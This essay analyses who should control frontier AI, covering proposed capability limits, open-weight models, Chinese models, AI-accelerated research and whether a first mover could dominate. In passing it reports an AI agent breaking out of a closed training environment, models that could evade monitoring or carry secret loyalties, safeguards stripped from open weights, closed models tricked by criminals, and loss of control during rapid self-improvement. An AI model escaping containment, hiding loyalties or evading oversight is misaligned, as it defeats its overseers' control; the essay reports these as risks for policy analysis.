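Altman and Brockman want the companies to deal with that pressure together. In their November post, they propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it and surrender human control over the future.

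A limit requires a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity earlier that month. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. Before each word or fragment in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it assigned probability pᵢ to the continuation that actually appears, the average "loss" over N fragments is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

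Perplexity is measured in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. Mowshowitz also quotes a post on X in which a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained why perplexity might be better than counting computing operations, the method used in the California law and the FRONTIER Act. Much recent progress seems to come from getting more out of the same amount of computing, which a limit on operations would miss.

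Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit because it doesn't account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

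*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples, which are four older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. Even honest companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would measure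 a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

His objections about what to measure seem right, but they do not address a larger gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

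### Whether restraint survives competition

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause AI development. If each is willing to pause as long as the other does, they need only a reliable way to check on each other. If each prefers to keep going whatever the other does, because the leader takes most of the market, they also need a penalty big enough to change their minds. The companies talk as though they are in the first situation, but they would have good reason to talk that way in the second too.

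There is some evidence that companies can restrain themselves. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. No agreement was in place, and the company says the pause came at "a real competitive cost." But a short pause after an accident is much easier than stopping while everything seems to be going well, and the company's estimate of what it gave up is hard to check.

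Anthropic has been fairly clear that it won't slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads its filing as offering to host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to slow development deliberately only if the rest of the industry does too. He also finds that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid this kind of self-improvement "without human oversight". The two statements are compatible only as long as human oversight can keep up with the self-improvement Anthropic plans.

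Anthropic also has a financial reason to release its best product. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is about twelve years of sales at the rate of its third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. The commitments run over many years and the company expects to grow, but with bills this large it can't easily hold the product back for long.

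People inside the companies doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough. In September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that every laboratory's methods for aligning and monitoring its models were still too weak to justify "scaling at maximum speed" for long (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce commitments that are now voluntary (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). In July more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

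Amodei has proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. A law like that would move the industry to private ownership under government oversight, which company control was supposed to make unnecessary. Jensen Huang suspects that some companies want rules for their own advantage. That might explain part of their support for regulation, but it probably doesn't explain a petition from their staff.

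Agreed limits would also weaken the check that makes company control attractive. Companies that coordinate how fast they improve their products behave a little like a cartel, and they would probably want the government's approval to avoid breaking competition law. They would have less reason to expose one another, too, because a scandal at one could end the agreement.

A company that never joined could carry on. Meta hasn't volunteered its models for outside evaluation, according to SmarterX, a firm that teaches businesses about AI. The members also couldn't bind developers of open models abroad, whose models were on average only about four months behind in the first part of 2026. If the leading companies stopped for much longer than that, anyone with enough hardware might soon be able to download a model as good as the ones they were holding back.

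### Putting the models in everyone's hands

Supporters of individual control argue that if many people hold comparable AI systems, nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate, because one party's power over the others depends on how much better its system is. If a single company has a model that finds a hundred unknown flaws in a bank's software, it can rob or blackmail the bank. If the bank had run a comparable model over the same software a month earlier, it would have found and fixed most of those flaws. Supporters apply the same reasoning to a citizen contesting a tax bill against an office full of AI lawyers, and to a small country facing a large one.

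Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out a careful version of this idea in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He calls his position "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and "acc" for accelerating technology. He wants people to work first on technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as secure software, better indoor air and faster vaccines, so that a world with many powerful actors stays safe without a central authority to police it.

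Buterin does not trust this balance completely. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested building chips that would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold permission to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could keep their own machines running while stopping everyone else's. Buterin distrusts central control, so his willingness to suggest this shows how much he thinks could go wrong before the defences are ready.

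Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made a more commercial version of the case. In a July 2025 essay he promised everyone "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help them pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with centrally directed systems meant to automate all valuable work. A year later, in a newspaper article summarised by SmarterX, he argued that superintelligence will arrive anyway, so what matters is who gets to use it.

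A person can have a personal assistant without controlling it. Zuckerberg's essay also said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through online access, with the weights withheld. A person who uses such a model depends on Meta, which can change the assistant's behaviour, read what the user types if its own rules allow, or close the account. Of the four powers described earlier, the user would get only a share of control over use, and only while Meta agreed.

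Right-to-compute laws address a different threat, which comes from government. The first, passed by Montana in 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing equipment for lawful purposes. If a state restriction infringes their basic rights to property and free expression, the government must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The law gives Montanans who own computers a good argument in court against the state government, but it does not bind Congress or provide computing equipment to people who lack it.

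### How far behind open models are

The balance works only if open models, which people can download, are close to the best models. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

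The gap between open and closed models varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence in October, when Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI institute had put it at four to seven months in the summer. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single figure doesn't show which abilities they have and which they lack.

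The gap between open and closed models may already matter little for ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that in July the median leading open model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest cost about 90% less.

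But writing ordinary software would not let anyone dominate the world, and the figures probably understate the gap that matters, because they compare open models only with closed models the public can use. Tech Jack Solutions attributes to Epoch AI the caution that a company that keeps its strongest system to itself is further ahead than any such comparison can show. Publishing weights therefore protects people less against a secret project than against companies that sell what they build.

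Supporters of individual control want the gap between closed and open models to be as small as possible, so that nobody gets far ahead. People who worry more about criminals want it large enough for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. OpenAI calls this period the "defenders window", a phrase it adopted from Brockman, and expects open models to increasingly approach today's frontier. No gap can fully satisfy both groups, and six months may not be enough for a hospital that takes a year to replace its software.

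### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off its two restricted models in June. But if a developer publishes a model and later finds that it can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can only remove the file from its own website and can't delete the copies people have saved.

People can also remove the safeguards from their copies. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone could do this to GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It says an American developer found the model about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

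Whether this is a disaster depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. In software, a fix is as easy to copy as an exploit, and a defender with the source code can search it for flaws before an attacker does. But defenders have to install the fix on every machine, while an attacker needs only one they missed. In biology the defender is usually much worse off, because a pathogen can spread in weeks and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Buterin's programme is meant to change these conditions, but developers publish new models every few weeks, and nobody can install air filters in the world's buildings that quickly.

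In an early case in South Korea, attackers broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. According to reports the committee cites, they used an open-source tool from China running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Companies use such tools to test their own security, so the banks could have run it on themselves first, but evidently they either had not done so or had not acted on the results.

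The problem gets worse as more people have access. Suppose a million people can run a model that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying and succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5% a year. Both inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them, but the calculation shows that a population can be almost entirely harmless and still be dangerous. People with comparable models can resist anyone who tries to rule them, but those models are much less useful against someone who only wants to destroy and doesn't care about surviving the response.

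Supporters of open weights can answer that this argument would also count against publishing chemistry textbooks. They can add that companies' customers also include criminals, who sometimes trick closed models into helping them. Both replies have force while models add little to what a skilled person could already do, but they weaken as models become able to do the skilled work themselves.

### The cost of running one

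A person who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored compactly at half a byte each. A top graphics card for a home computer in 2025 had 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the whole model would take 44 cards, and running it would take additional memory. Slower and cheaper methods exist, but they would be of little use to someone who needed many answers quickly.

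Smaller models can run on expensive home machines. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, roughly level with the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and 17 points below GPT-5.5. Newer small models have probably made up some of that difference. Still, the gap is a good deal longer for someone using their own computer than the four months for a company with a server room.

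Most people would rent the hardware rather than buy it, and the data centre's owner could refuse to serve them, by choice or under a government order. Even a large company may use someone else's machines. Airbnb runs modified versions of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American service providers' computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

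Equal access to weights would also leave people with very unequal power. A company with 100,000 advanced chips can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem at once, while an individual with the same weights can run one copy, or rent enough chips to run a few. To give everyone a comparable system, a government would have to distribute computing power too, and none of the right-to-compute laws attempts that.

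### The warning about Chinese models

Individuals also depend on somebody else to train the models. In 2026 the best open models are Chinese, which worries Congress. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use these models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny, one Airbnb assistant built on Qwen handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees do not accuse the companies of breaking any law.

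The chairmen compare these models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model could be harder to remove, because a company can download it, alter it, rename it and build it into other products, and later buyers may never learn where it came from. The chairmen fear that the original developer's priorities will remain in the altered model. They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from American models.

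The comparison with Huawei works better for hidden behaviour than for dependence. Huawei's equipment needed updates and spare parts from Huawei, whereas a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does. Airbnb and DoorDash had also never paid a Chinese developer, so Beijing has no obvious way to cut them off from the version they have, though it could deny them the next one. The committee notes that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If that happened, a company that had relied on free models might be using an outdated one within a year or so.

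Hidden behaviour is a harder problem for supporters of individual control. Someone who holds the weights decides how to use a model but doesn't know how its maker trained it. A secret loyalty could survive in every copy, so a million people running the model would be much less independent of one another than they appeared. Publishing the weights at least lets outside researchers study them directly, which gives them a chance to find such a flaw.

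*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, supported the chairmen. He told Smalley that cost-conscious companies would always neglect security for a lower price, and that China knew this.

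The chairmen do not want to end open weights. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require records of which models a product contains, and build an American open-weight programme to compete. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models and publicise the dangers of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If it works, Americans could download good models made by American companies. Those companies would still decide which models to publish, though the government would also have a say if public money paid for the work.

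## Would the first to build powerful AI gain a decisive advantage?

Deciding who should control frontier AI is most urgent if nobody can ever catch up with whoever builds powerful AI first. That would take four steps. First, AI has to make AI research much faster. Second, the faster research has to turn a lead of a few months into a large lead in capability. Third, the leader has to turn that capability into force. Fourth, it has to do so before rivals can copy, steal or sabotage its system, or deter it from acting. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 24% chance. That is unlikely, but few people would accept a 24% risk of permanent domination.

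### How a lead of months could grow

Researchers at a frontier company think of changes to the way a model learns, write the code, test the changes on small models and keep the few that help. Thousands of copies of a good enough AI could do all of this in parallel, and each improvement would make the next model a better researcher. Computing power and electricity would still limit the work. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of this argument think AI might ease those limits too, by designing better chips and speeding up their production.

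How much a lead grows depends on how much automation speeds up research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both have been improving at the same pace. The leader automates its research and moves ten times faster, and the rival does the same three months later. In those three months the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old pace, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader's automation began. The gap has grown from three months of progress to 30. If automation only doubles the speed, the gap grows to six months.

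Once both have automated research, they move equally fast and the gap stops growing. The rival is still behind by what used to be 30 months of progress, but it can now make that progress in three months. The leader would therefore have little time to exploit its advantage unless its speed kept rising. Supporters of the claim expect its speed to keep rising because better models are also better at research.

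Theft and diminishing returns both shrink the gap, as the same example shows.

| What happens | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| The leader moves ten times faster | 30 |
| The leader moves twice as fast | 6 |
| Ten times faster, but the rival steals the model after one month and has it working two weeks later | 5 |
| Ten times faster for one month, five times for the next, then twice | 17, later falling to 6 |

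The theft case assumes that the thief has as many chips as the leader. A thief with a tenth as many could hardly use the stolen model for research. If returns diminish, the leader finds the easy improvements first and then slows down. The rival finds the same improvements three months later, while the leader is progressing slowly, and closes most of the gap.

Slow manufacturing doesn't change the gap in capability, but it shrinks the gap in weapons. Suppose the leader designs a new weapon at the end of its three-month head start and needs a year to build the factories. The rival, now moving just as fast, can finish the same design three months later and start building its own factories. The leader would then be the only one with the weapon for three months, and its rival would have had a year to notice the construction.

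### The case for a decisive lead

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that a company could gain a decisive advantage. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the same premise as the case for open models, that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Auditors and police forces may soon depend on it too. This dependence is tolerable while several companies sell systems of similar quality. But if one company automates its research a few months before the others, its AI may become so much better that no other system can defend against it. People would then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

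From there she sees two routes to power. The company could sell its AI to the army and the police, who would come to depend on a system that might secretly obey the chief executive. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons capable of threatening the American military. She thinks there is "a good chance" of a vast gap in capability but calls the weapons merely plausible, and says that both depend on how fast AI improves. (Her remedies would make companies sell the models they use internally and train them to obey the law.)

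Forethought's point that a company's own state can step in by force might not hold if the police's communications, intelligence and drones ran on the company's AI. But a government would have to let that dependence develop over months or years, with other suppliers available for most of that time. A company building secret weapons would not need the government's cooperation, but it would need factories, which are hard to hide.

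Aschenbrenner believes a few months could be decisive, based on a similar argument about states. In a rapid intelligence explosion, AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, and he expects the stronger AI to bring superhuman hacking and billions of drones. He thinks the leading democracies could then offer China a deal. They would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would stop trying to compete. Amadori and colleagues note that this plan assumes the democracies will win, although Aschenbrenner himself calls China a formidable adversary.

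A modest gap in capability might also have sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues discuss military "traps", moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly several steps later. If a trap takes eight steps to close, a side whose AI can reliably plan ten steps ahead can set it, and an opponent that plans six ahead will not see it. An opponent that planned eight ahead would, so two more steps of planning could make a large difference on the battlefield. Even so, winning a campaign this way would not necessarily win the war, let alone permanent control of the world.

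### Why capability might not become force

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant many of the assumptions behind racing but still doubt that the winner would dominate. An actor with AI at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, they argue, but it doesn't follow that level 30 defeats level 29. Aschenbrenner compares an army that has superintelligence with one that doesn't, and those are distant levels. A short lead in time is decisive only if the leader gets far ahead in capability and stays there long enough to act.

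Rivals can prevent a decisive advantage in several ways. They can train their own models on the leader's answers, a method called distillation, which needs only a customer account. Some researchers also think that each advance takes more computing power and data than the last, which would make catching up easier than advancing the frontier. Rivals can also steal the leader's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can stop a well-funded state that makes the theft a priority. In 2025 most experts placed AI companies at level two or three, and reaching the top levels would take more than a few months' work. AI may help companies protect their weights, but it may also help thieves steal them.

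Armies also adopt technology slowly. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military was "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". An army has to buy equipment, retrain its officers and change its plans before a better model helps. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity, which many owners first used just to replace a central engine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on historical work by Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that armies can quickly turn advances in AI into dominance. In their view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and there has been slow progress on robots that could build them quickly.

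Cyberattack is the main exception, because it needs no factory. A company or state with much better AI could attack millions of computers on the day it decided to. There is some reason for doubt, since even countries with strong cyber forces have seldom done severe, well-aimed damage this way, including in wartime. But those attackers were human, and much better AI might change that. A short lead could therefore matter soonest in cyberattack, though an attacker who disabled an enemy's power grid would still have to deal with the enemy's army.

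Whoever builds powerful AI first must also control it to gain a decisive advantage. If the AI improves so fast that its makers can't check whether it still obeys them, the rapid progress that put them ahead may also make them lose control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore count loss of control as a reason to doubt that racing would give any country dominance. The argument is logically sound but not reassuring, since an AI that nobody controlled wouldn't make anyone safer.

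### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Russia, China and other nuclear powers can answer an attack by destroying the attacker's cities. To dominate them, whoever leads in AI would have to take that ability away. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible with better sensors and missile defence, and with robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

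The leader in AI would need near-perfect results to disarm a nuclear rival. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the leader would need about a 99.95% chance for each weapon. Real weapons do not survive or fail independently, because one submarine carries many and one broken communications link could disable hundreds. A single flaw in the rival's defenses could therefore help the leader greatly. But the leader could not rehearse the whole operation, and if it made a mistake, the surviving weapons would destroy some of its cities.

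Submarines are the hardest part of the problem. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. At that pace, before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, sensing technology would be 50 years past what designers expected at the end of that submarine's life. The sensors would detect the small magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, perhaps using superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Researchers have used AI to look for such materials but had confirmed no breakthrough by early 2026. Even with one, a navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across oceans.

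AI could make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a usable advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how swarms of autonomous weapons might attack command posts too fast for anyone to respond, and how AI might locate missiles and submarines. If a government even suspects that a rival has these abilities, it has reason to keep its weapons ready to fire at short notice and to treat ambiguous signals as an attack. AI that speeds up military decisions would also leave leaders less time to call one another. Whoever leads in AI could therefore weaken deterrence enough to make everyone less safe, including themselves, long before they could disarm a rival.

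### How close the leaders are, and how fast they are moving

Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. As of the end of 2026, this has not happened, although the later cycles have hardly begun.

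The American lead over China has also looked short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures from Stanford's index in which the performance gap fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures are now old, but the four-month average gap between open and closed models also suggests a short lead, since the best open models are Chinese. None of these comparisons covers unreleased models or tests models as weapons.

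The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks reading Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on a combined set of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about question difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current extra speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

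Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the reason, Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could copy some of what makes it fast, which counts against a lasting lead.

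Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's capability depends on the computing power that trained it, multiplied by improvements in method. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. To double the total pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast if they used to contribute half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if they used to contribute two-thirds.

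Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she assumes discoveries are coming two to three times as fast, which requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so the required speedup rises over time, and she guesses that it is now around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. Kwa (2026), also of METR, had estimated from the amount of code they produced that coding agents alone made them more than twice as fast, though some of his colleagues disagree.

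So Anthropic's researchers may be working ten times faster while its models improve only twice as fast. At that rate, the three-month lead in the earlier example becomes six months of progress at the old pace, and only if rivals have not accelerated too. Six months of progress is 7 or 8 points, about the gap between the best open and closed models on Epoch AI's index, if Anthropic's internal version uses a similar scale. If the models improved ten times as fast, the same lead would become thirty months of progress, or about 37 points. For a lead to become decisive, the pace of improvement would have to keep rising well beyond what METR found.

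OpenAI has also accelerated, judging by the pretraining loss figures in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity increased from about 2% to about 14%.

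AI need not have caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, an anonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, says that OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem and released the results of two years of ordinary research in a single model around March, just when the acceleration begins. If that is right, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up. Epoch AI had also found faster progress on three of four measures by April. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique can therefore speed up progress even if research is not automated.

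Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do, as Kaplan showed with OpenAI's older models. In December METR tried to explain why OpenAI's loss had broken from its earlier trend while two indices of capability had not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better may well be a better programmer, but the loss data don't measure whether it can plan a campaign, find a submarine or run a factory.

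### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In the group's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose to keep over the best human research team in the world. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

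Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported almost no change in their forecasts. METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the shift since then. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Even the group's most aggressive forecast in August had put the chance of reaching that level by November below 4%. The new forecasts and Cotra's calculation both draw on METR's study, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between two separate investigations would.

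The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. The methods in the November update give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, while a simpler model described in METR's *Notes* in February 2026 predicted nearly complete automation of AI research around 2032. Forecasts that change this much in a few months should have wide error bars, though the latest evidence has moved them earlier.

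These forecasts cover research and office work, so they help in estimating how large a lead in capability might become but reveal little about how fast anyone could build weapons. Lifland and colleagues also think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights. So some of the people most convinced that an intelligence explosion is near also give a reason to doubt that the leader could keep its advantage.

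### A belief that is dangerous even if false

A government that fears its rival will dominate it by building superintelligence first has a reason to attack while it still can, even if superintelligence would not really give the rival a decisive advantage. Let q be the probability the government assigns to being dominated, D the harm it expects from domination, and A the harm it expects from attacking. Assuming an attack would work, the government does better by attacking if q × D is greater than A. If it judges domination to be five times as bad as the consequences of an attack, any q above 20% is enough.

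Pruet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing gradual with abrupt progress. A country that is behind has little reason to risk a war to stop its rival if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but a much stronger reason if it expects a sudden and decisive change. A government that thinks it has time to respond is less likely to strike first, so public claims that a few months will decide the outcome may themselves be dangerous.

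Data centres are easy to attack. On 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain, causing outages in the region. A month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets, alongside arms makers such as Boeing. It then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, but did not. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use the episode to show how vulnerable data centres are to cheap drones. The episode is not evidence that Iran feared superintelligence, but a state that did fear it would know that it could hit data centres with missiles.

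The belief that the first to build powerful AI would gain a decisive advantage can also start a race to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries, in which only the order of the scores matters. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0, so each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race to 1, because haste makes disasters more likely, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not dominate.

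They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country in their revised game still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it scores 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So their argument also depends on the claim that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, which would leave both with 1 instead of 3. That claim is plausible. They cite a 2025 study that found no good public evidence that China was racing to AGI. American leaders who announce a race give China a reason to join one.

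Belief in a lasting lead also affects domestic law. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up safety rules to win the race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters had warned that without it the country would lose to China. Abiri objects that a country loses more than it gains if it gives up its rules permanently for a lead of a few months. That is right if rivals do catch up within months, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion would reply that a lead of a few months is enough to decide the outcome.

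### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a way to make the first-strike incentive stabilising. They agree that a state with the only superintelligence might overwhelm everyone else, and compare it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They infer that no major power will let a rival get that far. A state that saw a rival's project approaching superintelligence could sabotage it covertly, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every major power knew this, none would begin such a project. They call this arrangement mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

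Mutually assured destruction, which MAIM's name recalls, relies on the threat of punishment after an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to interrupt a rival's research project before it succeeds, so each side has to know how far the other has got. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still had to guess how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and a foreign intelligence service would usually see less. Pruet and colleagues also ask whether AI could make major discoveries inside a data centre that looks ordinary from outside.

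Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study, because it could slow everyone down and give safety research more time. But they doubt it could last. Better methods and chips reduce the computing power a given model needs, and developers are learning to spread training over many sites, so eventually there may be no single large data centre to threaten.

Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. If guards and AI-written software kept out saboteurs and hackers, a state could stop its rival only with missiles, so it would have to choose between accepting the rival's progress and starting a war. A state might also bomb a building because it mistakenly thought its rival was training a dangerous model there. MAIM also fails if any major power thinks that superintelligence is harmless or that its rivals wouldn't attack, because that power would go ahead and provoke the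 strike.

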